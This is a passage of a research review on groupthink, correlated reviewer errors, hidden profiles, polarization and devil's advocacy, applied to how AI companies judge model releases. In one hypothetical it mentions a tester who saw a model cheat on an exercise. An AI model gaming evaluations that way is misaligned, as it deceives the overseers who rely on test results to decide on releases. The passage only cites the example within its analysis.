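Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is partly true by definition. A directive leader pushes one option and cuts short discussion of the others, so the group discusses fewer options. The objection applies less to the finding that members of these groups also mentioned fewer facts, because a leader can argue for a solution without stopping anyone from mentioning an inconvenient detail.

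A bigger limitation is that the experiments have not shown that decisions get worse. Turner and Pratkanis point out that the experiments on leadership found no harm to the group's performance, and Flowers did not measure the quality of the solutions. So the laboratory evidence supports a link between a directive leader and a thinner discussion, but Janis's claim that this leads to worse decisions rests on the case studies.

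### Procedures, pressure and accountability

Janis expected methodical procedures to protect a group from groupthink, and Esser sees some support for this in the laboratory, but the support is thin. Courtright found less disagreement in cohesive groups told to cooperate and save time, but their solutions were no worse. Callaway and Esser found worse decisions in cohesive groups without a procedure, but only after re-sorting their data. Callaway, Marriott and Esser found in a 1985 experiment that groups with a procedure took longer and decided no better. The remaining evidence comes from Kameda and Sugimori, who were not testing groupthink. Their groups made poorer decisions when a choice had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

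Experimenters have rarely put groups under real stress. In Gladstein and Reilly's management simulation, Tycoon, a threat made players more stressed and narrowed the information they used, but did not centralize control. Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that groups of forceful people were less anxious and made better decisions than groups of milder ones. Esser attributes this to forceful people finding disagreement less stressful, so that they have less need to end it by agreeing.

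Laboratory tests have given fairly good support to the effect of accountability, which is missing from Janis's list of conditions. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had students play prison administrators who had to make three decisions after a riot. They told some groups that members would answer for the decisions individually, told others that they would answer as a group, and told the rest nothing about accountability. Groups that expected to answer for their decisions had more trouble agreeing, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. Their decisions were also better, although Esser notes that a single rater judged the quality. Individual accountability had a stronger effect than collective accountability. When Kroon tested the idea again in 1992 with a task about choosing business-school applicants, accountability made influence more equal in groups of men but not in groups of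 women.

Kroon's team expected accountability to help only when a group is trying to avoid facing a likely failure, not when it sees a chance of great success and overrates its prospects. That distinction matters for AI companies, where a release is usually both an opportunity and a danger, but no one has tested it there.

### Insulation and like-mindedness

Only Moorhead and Montanari have studied insulation in the laboratory, and they measured it in existing student teams without changing it. Insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted. Contrary to his predictions, they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

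None of the eleven laboratory studies in Esser's review tested ideological homogeneity by comparing groups of like-minded people with groups of people who disagreed. The closest they came was in how some experimenters created cohesion. Courtright and Callaway told students that they were compatible, and Turner's team had participants list things they had in common. But two students who both like hiking may still disagree about Joe and the assembly line. The similarity had nothing to do with the question the group had to decide, and shared beliefs about that question are the ones that ought to harm its decision.

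Homogeneity, the condition most relevant to AI companies, is among the least tested in the groupthink model. *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (Won-Woo Park, 2000) reports a test of all 24 variables in the model that included a measure of homogeneity. But Park put the groups together for the study, so the members had no shared history or doctrine of the kind that critics worry about. Evidence on how like-mindedness affects a group's judgment has to come from outside groupthink research.

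### Park's test of the whole model

Park's experiment is the most ambitious of these tests. In it, 64 groups of four students spent 50 minutes role-playing an unusual and complicated dilemma. Park taped the sessions, analysed what the students said and gave them a questionnaire covering every part of the model: antecedents, symptoms, defects and outcome.

Park found support for two of the 23 causal links that Janis had predicted. Aldag adds in his 2022 article that seven others were statistically significant in the wrong direction. With 23 tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant result, but Park got nine. Sixty-four groups is a small sample for a model of this size, so some of the 14 links that showed no effect may be real but weak, but the small sample does not explain why so many links were significant in the wrong direction.

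Park called Janis's predictions "only partially correct". Aldag finds this remarkably generous, and he has a point, because two results matched the predictions and seven went the opposite way.

Poor measurement may explain some of the failure. Park complained in 1990 that most symptoms are private thoughts, which observers cannot see. Esser found only two studies that used questionnaires to measure all eight symptoms, and one of them used a commercial questionnaire called the Groupthink Index. Psychologists check such questionnaires with a statistic called alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently and close to 0 when they do not. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The index as a whole reached 0.70, but its scales for the separate symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. For the lowest-scoring symptom, answers to the five questions were almost unrelated.

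Self-reports can also mislead because a group can let a doubter raise harmless objections and then honestly report that it welcomes dissent. Turner's team noted this problem, drawing on Janis's account of the Vietnam decisions. In a staff survey at an AI company, employees who often argue about the details of a safety test may likewise say that debate is open, even if nobody ever questions whether to release the model.

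### Are the experiments too artificial?

Defenders of Janis can reply that students in a classroom have no power or history together, and their decisions can't endanger their country. Turner and Pratkanis borrow the term "disconfirmation dilemma" for the resulting problem that a prediction could fail because of either a bad theory or a bad test. Although they criticize the model, Aldag and Fuller agree that relying on students is a problem. No experimenter had used military planners, managers or politicians. To Aldag and Fuller, Janis seems to have dismissed the experiments, since his 1989 book cites none of them.

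The defence has some merit. Cohesion finally did harm when Turner's team gave their students something to lose, though they risked only embarrassment on a training video. Callaway and Esser's data may be weak evidence, but they suggest that moderate cohesion helps and high cohesion hurts, and no laboratory group is nearly as cohesive as a presidential inner circle.

Artificial conditions should weaken an effect, but several of the effects Janis predicted were reversed. Groups whose members had the most history together, such as the classmates in Leana's study, censored themselves less. The effect of directive leadership also appeared repeatedly in the laboratory, so experiments there can reveal something about groups. Cohesion predicted groupthink no better in the historical cases, where the stakes were very high.

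Supporters of this defence seldom mention that it also limits where the model applies. If ordinary groups are too calm for laboratory tests to count against the model, critics cannot then apply it to routine meetings at an AI company.

Aldag and Fuller raise a different problem with the looser version of the theory, in which a few symptoms are enough. Confidence in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups that have to solve a problem, and sometimes they help, for instance when the majority is right. The psychologist Robert Baron went further in a 2005 review, arguing that suppressed dissent and overconfident, one-sided decisions are common in groups even where Janis's antecedents are absent. In his view, they arise when members identify with the group, the group has a norm about which answer is right, and members doubt their ability to judge for themselves. All three conditions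 could easily be present in a team that has to judge an unfamiliar risk from a new AI model, but they could also be present in a hospital committee or a parish council.

If the symptoms of groupthink are as common as Baron thought, finding them at an AI company means little without a comparison group, such as a drug maker or an airline. The Challenger studies also lacked a comparison group. Critics would have to argue that AI companies have more of these symptoms than other companies, or that the same amount does more damage in them.

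Newer experiments have not settled any of this. The latest laboratory experiment in Rose's 2011 review dates from 2001, and Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of research had become more apparent since the 1990s. The most recent test he discusses is Park's. Aldag suspects groupthink's fame discourages new work, because people are unimpressed by results that support it and dismiss those that do not.

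### What the experiments predict for an AI company

Of the conditions Janis thought lead to groupthink, only directive leadership has enough laboratory support to justify a forecast. If an executive argues for a release or commits to a launch date before the reviewers have finished, the people who decide will probably learn less of what individual evaluators know.

An insider could test this in much the same way Flowers did. For each release, the insider would list the findings that only one or two evaluators held, then count how many appear in the document the chief executive reads before deciding. To make the comparison fair, the insider would compare releases of similar size and novelty from the same company, some with an early commitment to launch and some without. If about the same share of findings reaches the chief executive in both groups, the best-supported part of the model does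 not carry over to AI companies. If a smaller share does after an early commitment, the company has a problem worth fixing, although the experiments do not show that its decisions will turn out worse.

The accountability results support a more tentative forecast that reviewers who must sign a risk judgment by name will take longer to agree, and accept less risk, than reviewers who issue it as a committee. This forecast is most likely to fail when the company sees the new model as its chance to pull ahead of its rivals.

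## What happens when like-minded people judge together

Mathematicians and psychologists outside the groupthink tradition have studied like-minded groups more directly and found several ways that people who think alike can misjudge something together. These errors can occur without a domineering leader or hidden doubts, even among people who don't know one another.

### How many independent judges a company has

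Suppose 200 employees privately estimate how often a new model will help users do something it should refuse. If their errors are unrelated, the high and low guesses partly cancel out, and the average is much closer to the truth than a typical guess. But colleagues' errors are rarely unrelated, because people who have read the same papers and run the same tests tend to err in the same direction, as the intelligence agencies did over Iraq.

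Statisticians measure this with the correlation, r, between two people's errors. At r = 0 one person's error gives no clue to the other's, and at r = 1 both make exactly the same mistake. If n people's errors vary by the same amount and every pair has correlation r, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one person's error has variance s², averaging m independent estimates leaves an error variance of s²/m, and averaging n correlated estimates leaves s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

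| People | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.57 | 3.29 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 9.98 | 3.33 |

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own, and averaging shrinks only the second part. The correlation between people's errors, r, is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. It limits a group to the accuracy of 1/r independent judges, which is 3.33 when r = 0.3. At that correlation, a company that grows from 200 people to 5,000 gains the equivalent of 0.04 of an independent judge. Five people whose errors correlate at 0.1 do better than 5,000 whose errors correlate at 0.3.

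The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, because no AI company has published a measurement for its own reviewers. It probably also varies by question. Staff might make largely unrelated mistakes about a model's knowledge of chemistry but nearly identical ones about what a rival would do. The formula also assumes that people are equally good judges and that somebody averages their estimates, whereas members of a real committee talk to each other and defer to experts.

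Correlated errors are hard to notice because they leave the average number of mistakes unchanged. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, an essay for a student prize at Cambridge, uses the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)r, to describe how widely an organisation's losses vary. As r rises, more of the mistakes happen together, so most quarters go well and a few go very badly. A company could therefore build a good safety record while its reviewers shared a serious blind spot. Shuttle managers could also point to a long record of safe returns.

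Some evidence suggests that the way people reason affects r, the correlation between their errors. Hatmi cites experiments by Keck and Tang in which errors were almost uncorrelated in groups that combined different ways of thinking, but strongly correlated in groups whose members all thought the same way.

### What variety adds to an estimate

The formula describes how a group does on average over many questions. For a single question, an exact identity holds, which the social scientist Scott Page popularized as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The squared error of the group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates. Squared error is the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth.

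Four reviewers might estimate that a model breaks a certain rule 10, 10, 12 and 8 percent of the time, when the true rate is 20 percent. Their average is 10 percent, so the group's squared error is 100. Individually they miss by 10, 10, 8 and 12 points, and the squares of those misses average 102. The difference of 2 is the variance of the four estimates. Averaging hardly helps because all four reviewers underestimate the rate by similar amounts.

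It is tempting to conclude that the group needs more variety. The table shows what happens when different newcomers join.

| Estimates | Group's average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 12, 8 | 10 | 102 | 2 | 100 |
| The same, plus 0 | 8 | 161.6 | 17.6 | 144 |
| The same, plus 20 | 12 | 81.6 | 17.6 | 64 |
| The same, plus 2 and 18 | 10 | 122.7 | 22.7 | 100 |

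Adding a fifth reviewer who says 0 increases the variance as much as adding one who says 20, but the first makes the group's estimate worse and the second makes it better. Adding two reviewers who say 2 and 18 increases the variance most but leaves the estimate unchanged. Uninformed guesses increase the variance, but they also increase the members' average error, and the two increases can cancel out.

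Page's identity is true of any set of numbers, so it cannot show that variety causes accuracy. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the identity and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using it to advocate diversity. An AI company would judge risks more accurately if it hired someone who has seen models break the rule in a setting that the other four never tested. Hiring someone who dismisses every AI risk would help only if the staff were overrating the risks.

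### The claim that diversity trumps ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page summed up their theorem as "diversity trumps ability" in a 2004 paper that advocates of diverse teams still cite. Page later wrote that the theorem was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

In their model, a problem is a list of possible answers, each with a score. A problem solver is a fixed rule that takes an answer and either replaces it with a better one or leaves it alone. When one solver in a group gets stuck, another takes over, and the group stops when no solver can improve the answer. Hong and Page assumed that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, that for any other answer the pool contains some solver that can improve it, and that a single solver is the best on average.

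Romaniega gives a small example with four answers, a to d, and three solvers. The table shows which answer each solver ends up with.

| Starting answer | Score | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 does best alone, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But when it starts from a, it gets only as far as b, and a thousand copies of it would get no further. Solver 2 can go from b to c, and Solver 1 can then go from c to d, so together they always find the best answer. Solver 3 also differs from Solver 1, but those two together still get stuck at b.

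The theorem extends this to random draws. If the draws are large enough, a group picked at random from the pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the individually best solvers. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) showed that this result is nearly trivial. Suppose we pick a group of fifty from six solvers by rolling a die fifty times. The group will almost certainly include all six. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver. The first group wins because it includes the top solver along with everyone else. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because they left out the assumption that no two answers have the same score.

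Page suggested applying the theorem when choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants. Thompson replied that it does not apply to hiring, since an employer cannot clone the applicants.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. Each of their 6,840 solvers was a list of three step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver started on a circle of 2,000 numbers, looked ahead by each step in turn and moved whenever it found a higher number. A group of ten solvers picked at random did better than a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, then built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness. Kuehn in 2017 and Singer in 2019 published replies, which Romaniega describes as mostly about the simulation.

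Thompson is clearly right about the theorem. The simulation is more interesting than Thompson allows, because the ten best solvers in Thompson's own run overlap a good deal. Three of them use the step sizes 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two more share another set of three. The top performers on one measure can duplicate each other's methods, and a company that picks everyone with the same interview might have the same problem.

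The model fits risk judgments badly for another reason. Hong and Page assumed that all solvers score answers the same way and that none ever makes an answer worse. Romaniega points out that the random group therefore always reaches the right answer unanimously. Reviewers of an AI model cannot look up the score of an estimate, so they may hear the correct figure from a colleague and reject it. The theorem's remaining lesson is close to common sense, and Romaniega says much the same. A new member helps if they can make progress where the others are stuck.

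### Facts that only one member holds

Reviewers can also make mistakes because each knows something different and they never combine what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone.

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first of these experiments in 1985, with groups of four. Each group had the same facts between its members. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best option, compared with 18 percent when the researchers split the facts so that each member's share pointed to a worse option.

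Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to help. In some groups everyone's facts favoured the same wrong option, while in others two members' facts favoured one wrong option and two members' facts favoured another. The divided groups did no better, choosing the right option 12 percent of the time compared with 24 percent for the united groups. Later researchers mostly dropped the idea until Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested it again in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). They pointed out that people given facts meant to make them disagree do not always disagree.

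Students in the experiment played members of an airline's selection committee choosing a long-haul pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these points, chosen so that C looked mediocre and the others looked better. The students studied their sheets, wrote down a favourite and handed everything back. The experimenters then used those favourites to form 135 groups of three, and told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that the decision had to be unanimous.

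| First preferences in the group | Number of groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Members had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members favoured different wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the right candidate | 42 | 62% |

The third row matters most here because nobody in those groups began with the right answer, and they still found it more often than the groups that began in agreement. They may have done so because they discussed more. In the videotapes, groups with disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for unanimous groups. In one unanimous group, the members told one another their favourites, saw that they matched and chose that pilot without mentioning any facts. Groups with one dissenter succeeded about as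 often as groups in which all three members wanted different pilots.

The evidence that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong is modest. The difference between 7 percent (2 of 28 groups) and 26 percent (12 of 46) is barely significant (p = 0.044), and about three in four of the groups with disagreement still failed. The researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to use the students' existing preferences. Only 11 percent of students in a pretest favoured C from the start, and those few may have been better judges as well as useful dissenters, which would inflate the 62 percent. An earlier study by Brodbeck and colleagues had the same difficulty. Its fully divided groups succeeded half the time and its unanimous groups never did, but with three options and three members, each fully divided group included someone who favoured the right answer.

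These students had no reason to protect a colleague or please a boss. They saw little to discuss because they agreed. At an AI company, the tester who watched a model cheat on an exercise may not know what the security team has learned about how customers misuse the previous version, and neither fact may look alarming alone. If everyone arrives thinking the model is fit to release, the meeting will probably be short, and nobody may connect the two facts. Inviting everyone's views, as some of Flowers's trained leaders did, might not be enough, because people may not recognise that what they know is relevant. Members of a risk review do have an advantage over the students, who had to work from memory, because they can write their findings down and read one another's.

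### How discussion makes shared views more extreme

The most direct experiments on like-minded people concern group polarization. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) asked 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. According to the working paper that preceded the article, the gap between the cities had also widened, while opinions within the groups had become more alike.

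Psychologists usually give two explanations for why discussion tends to make like-minded groups more extreme. People in these groups hear mostly arguments for their own side, including some that are new to them. They also like to hold the group's view a little more firmly than the average member, and when everyone tries to do so, the average becomes more extreme.

The shift is apparently sincere. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) reported that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion. Polarization therefore differs from compliance, in which people hide their doubts. An anonymous survey can reveal hidden doubts, but at a company where discussion has polarized the staff, it would show everyone agreeing, and management might find this reassuring.

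Sixty-three people in two cities is a small sample, and political issues differ from technical ones. The experiment also cannot show that anyone became less accurate, because affirmative action has no correct answer to measure the shift against. People can move to a more extreme view because their group had good arguments for it.

Discussion can also move people toward the middle. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment in which more than 500 registered voters from around the United States deliberated together. The political scientist James Fishkin has described large shifts in such events. According to Colorado Politics (2026), Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent after discussions that covered the taxes these immigrants pay and their low crime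 rates. Unlike the Colorado groups, Fishkin's participants met people from the other party and worked from evidence. It is hard to tell which difference mattered more, so a company that wanted the same effect would be wise to copy both.

Polarization strengthens the views a group already shares, so like-minded staff at an AI company may become both more afraid of AI and more certain that their own company is the responsible one. Critics of AI companies sometimes assume instead that discussion will make such staff complacent.

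The Washington Post's account of Anthropic suggests that many of its staff both fear AI and trust the company. Greater fear of AI is a reason to hold a model back, but someone who also trusts the company may want to release it sooner, so that a careful developer sets the pace. Which belief has more influence depends on the question. Fear probably counts for more when the group asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and trust when it asks whether a rival would have released something similar anyway. Polarization alone therefore predicts that the staff will be too sure of their estimate of the risk, whatever it is, but not that they will underrate the risk.

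Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to the critics' charge. In 1993, Williams and Taormina found that groups whose members disagreed beforehand were less prone to underestimate risks than groups whose members agreed. Sniezek, whom they also cite, found less overconfidence in groups that began with disagreement. But Schulz-Hardt's team warned that most such studies measured how groups deliberate, not whether they decide better.

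### When the whole team asks the same AI

Shared error can also arise outside hiring and discussion, because people who would once have worked through a problem separately may now put it to the same AI model. The blog essay *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* attributes the name "Invisible Groupthink" to a 2026 paper. When a whole team consults one model at about the same time, its members converge without the usual warning signs, because nobody applied pressure or kept quiet. The essay gives no measurements from that paper, so this report treats the idea as a hypothesis. The effect would be correlated error, which the formula for r covers, and not groupthink by Janis's definition, since nobody is striving for unanimity.

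Good evidence shows that AI makes people's work more alike. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* describes an experiment in which people invented a toy that used a fan and a brick. Everyone who worked without AI came up with a unique idea, compared with 6 percent of those who used ChatGPT, and several ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an analysis of 67.9 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI methods published 67 percent more papers, while the range of topics in their fields shrank by about 5 percent.

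Similar output does not prove correlated error, since people may give the same answer because it is correct. Sameness is wasteful when people design toys, but for a risk judgment it matters whether people share the model's mistakes, and there is less evidence on that. *The Flattening* cites a study of 1,372 people in which about 80 percent followed an AI's advice even when it was wrong. Wrong advice cut their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they grew more confident whether the advice was right or wrong.

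Hatmi then simulated an organisation of 200 employees who rely on AI. Average errors fell by 38 percent, but the worst quarterly losses rose by 56 percent. These results follow from Hatmi's assumptions, which include a crisis in 8 percent of quarters and an AI that is least reliable in those quarters. They illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it in any real company.

Buying a second model from another company may not help much. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* also describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and the best models did so most often. KQED reports that researchers asked about 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and that the answers were often indistinguishable even between models from different companies. In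 Hatmi's simulation, spreading the work over several vendors cut the worst losses by only about 15 percent. Asking employees to record their own judgment before consulting the AI cut them by more.

AI may have the most influence on groups that already think alike. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using three language models and varying how agreeable and how personalized the AI was. A neutral AI had more influence in homogeneous groups than in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider treat the results as a source of hypotheses, which is sensible because the discussions were simulated.

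Teams can also lose sight of what their own members know. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to write an empirical paper with Claude, ChatGPT and other tools. The AI produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and private sessions with the AI made it harder for members to understand one another's work. The pilot was too small to do more than suggest a pattern, but a team working this way could end up with a new kind of hidden profile, in which each member's facts sit in a separate chat window.

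AI might also help a group pool its knowledge. An AI that read every evaluator's notes before a risk review might bring up the tester's fact and the security team's fact side by side, but only if it recognised that they belonged together.

AI companies face a special version of this problem because their staff can use the company's models to help judge its other models. If a new model shares a blind spot with the older one that helped write its tests, the tests will miss it, and every reviewer who relies on them will be wrong in the same way. Using several copies of a model as a panel might not fix this. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among AI agents can amplify the biases of single agents or create new ones.

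### Forecasts that a company could check

A company could measure its own r. Before each release, it would ask reviewers to write down forecasts separately, before any meeting, of outcomes it can measure within a few months, such as how often the model breaks a given rule in real use and how many weeks pass before outsiders publish a way around its safeguards. An equal number of qualified outsiders would make the same forecasts from the same test results. After several releases, the company would have enough forecasts to put them on a common scale and calculate how strongly their errors correlate.

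If shared beliefs distort the staff's judgment, insiders' errors will correlate more strongly than outsiders', and adding more insiders will barely improve the average. If the correlation between errors is 0.3, five reviewers are equivalent to 2.27 independent judges and twenty to 2.99. Outsiders may still be less accurate individually because they know the model less well, so the fairer test is whether including a few of their forecasts in the insiders' average brings it closer to the truth. If it does not, or if insiders' errors are no more correlated than outsiders', the shared beliefs are not doing the harm that critics expect.

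A shorter test would check for polarization. The company would ask reviewers anonymously, before and after a risk meeting, how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm and how much more careful the company is than its rivals. If the Colorado results hold here, the answers to both questions will bunch together and move further in the direction they already leaned, so a group that began worried may end up more worried. The prediction fails if the answers spread out, or if they move back toward the middle as they did among Fishkin's voters.

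## Experiments on dissent and devil's advocacy

If agreement cuts discussion short, a company could try adding disagreement. It could include someone who holds the opposing view, which psychologists call authentic dissent, or assign a member to argue against the group's favoured option, which is called devil's advocacy. Janis recommended devil's advocates, and companies find them convenient because even a team that agrees about everything can appoint one. Psychologists have mostly found that appointed critics are a poor substitute for real dissenters, while business researchers have mostly found that appointed critics help.

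### Nemeth's case for sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes the majority look for more information and consider more options.

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, explains that an unexpected opinion surprises people and makes them think harder to account for it. The psychologist Serge Moscovici held that they then check the evidence for their own view as well as the dissenter's. Nemeth holds that they also consider options that neither side has proposed.

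Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 percent of the time, and took this as a sign of the majority's power. This is weak evidence compared with the experiments, because what jurors hear at trial would lead most of them to the same verdict even if they didn't influence each other.

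In 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and had them communicate only by computer. Each person chose the compensation for "pain and suffering" in an injury case from eight options, ranging from under $75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which people favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000. Participants read scripted messages that they believed came from the other three. For some participants, all three others agreed with them. For others, one of the three appeared to argue sincerely for a high award. The rest saw the same arguments for a high award, but knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

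Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most ideas of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than the sincere-dissent group did.

Assigned dissent was worse than sincere dissent, but this does not support Nemeth's conclusion that a devil's advocate does the reverse of what people intend. That would require people to become more one-sided than they would have been with no objection, so the relevant comparison is with the participants whom everyone agreed with.

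### The 2001 experiment

Defenders of devil's advocacy could reply that participants in the injury-case experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, so they may have dismissed the arguments as a game. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by varying what people knew about the advocate.

Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One of the four was an accomplice of the researchers, who typed the same prewritten comments in every condition. There were four versions of this person:

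- a sincere dissenter
- a devil's advocate whose real opinion nobody knew
- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the arguments they had been asked to make

After the discussion, the participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

People who had heard the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and better ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. The most telling comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed the arguments, because participants read the same words from both and knew that both meant them. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to speak.

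Nemeth suggests that dissent takes no courage when it is assigned, and that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. If that is right, a safety researcher who already opposes a release would be more persuasive speaking unprompted than as the meeting's designated critic.

The scripted comments make this a clean comparison, but participants could not question the dissenter and get an unscripted reply. They also produced their solutions alone, so the experiment did not test whether any group made a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note in their review of research on dissent that reading a deviating opinion may differ from arguing with the person who holds it, and that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. A long list of original ideas is of little use in a risk review unless it includes a danger the reviewers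 had missed.

Nemeth also makes an exception for one kind of assigned criticism. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital has chosen a stock, it requires someone to spend several days writing a case against the decision and then answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this was about as close to authentic dissent as a routine could get. The task is still assigned, so sincerity cannot be all that matters. Several days of work may have some of the same effect as conviction, although nobody has tested Finchwood's memos against ordinary devil's advocacy.

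### Why business researchers recommend devil's advocates

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. In consensus, members talk freely until they agree. In devil's advocacy, critics raise objections to a plan, and in dialectical inquiry they must also offer a rival plan. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than the consensus groups and worked from better assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to keep working together.

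Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups with a formal critic did significantly better than the average of their members working alone. Consensus groups did not, so their discussion added little to what the members could do separately.

Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it, along with a 1996 review by Katzenstein, as evidence that both techniques raise the quality of group decisions.

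These studies make a different comparison from Nemeth's. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that past research found both techniques better than "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", in which decision-makers receive an expert's proposal and nobody challenges it. A devil's advocate can be better than that and still be worse than a colleague who disagrees.

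Devil's advocacy also means different things in the two kinds of research. Nemeth's advocate was a group member who everyone knew was playing a part. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people planning a company's strategy received the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical treatment in writing or on videotape. People who read a written critique don't have to wonder whether a colleague is sincere, so they may simply judge the arguments. Formal techniques also structure the discussion, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that this structure, rather than the disagreement, could be producing the benefit.

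The business experiments disagree about which technique is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups. The devil's advocacy groups worked from better assumptions but took longer. When members tended to think in simpler terms, devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations and less equal participation. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with business students and experienced managers in which dialectical inquiry left firms in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants also preferred it to the other two, contrary to earlier findings. This is a reason to ask critics in a safety review for an alternative, such as a smaller release with a date for reconsidering it. However, 25 groups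 and a business game are weak evidence.

### Comparing real and assigned disagreement directly

The best test would use both genuine dissent and devil's advocacy in the same experiment, with people who make decisions at work. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) came close to this. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member favoured a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

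The researchers tested whether each group would look mainly for information supporting the option it already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, because people who feel sure of a choice see less reason to look for evidence against it.

This study is better evidence for Nemeth's view than the scripted experiments, because the members could argue face to face and were not students. However, the 201 participants formed only 67 groups, about 17 for each combination of real and assigned disagreement. The study also measured the groups' search for information, not the quality of their final choices.

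Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives, then made a series of decisions in groups of three. Escalation fell in groups that began with different preferences and also had a devil's advocate. An AI company that has spent months and a great deal of computing power on a model is under similar pressure to carry on. An appointed critic might help it most where staff already disagree, perhaps because the role gives the minority a reason to keep talking, though this explanation is a guess.

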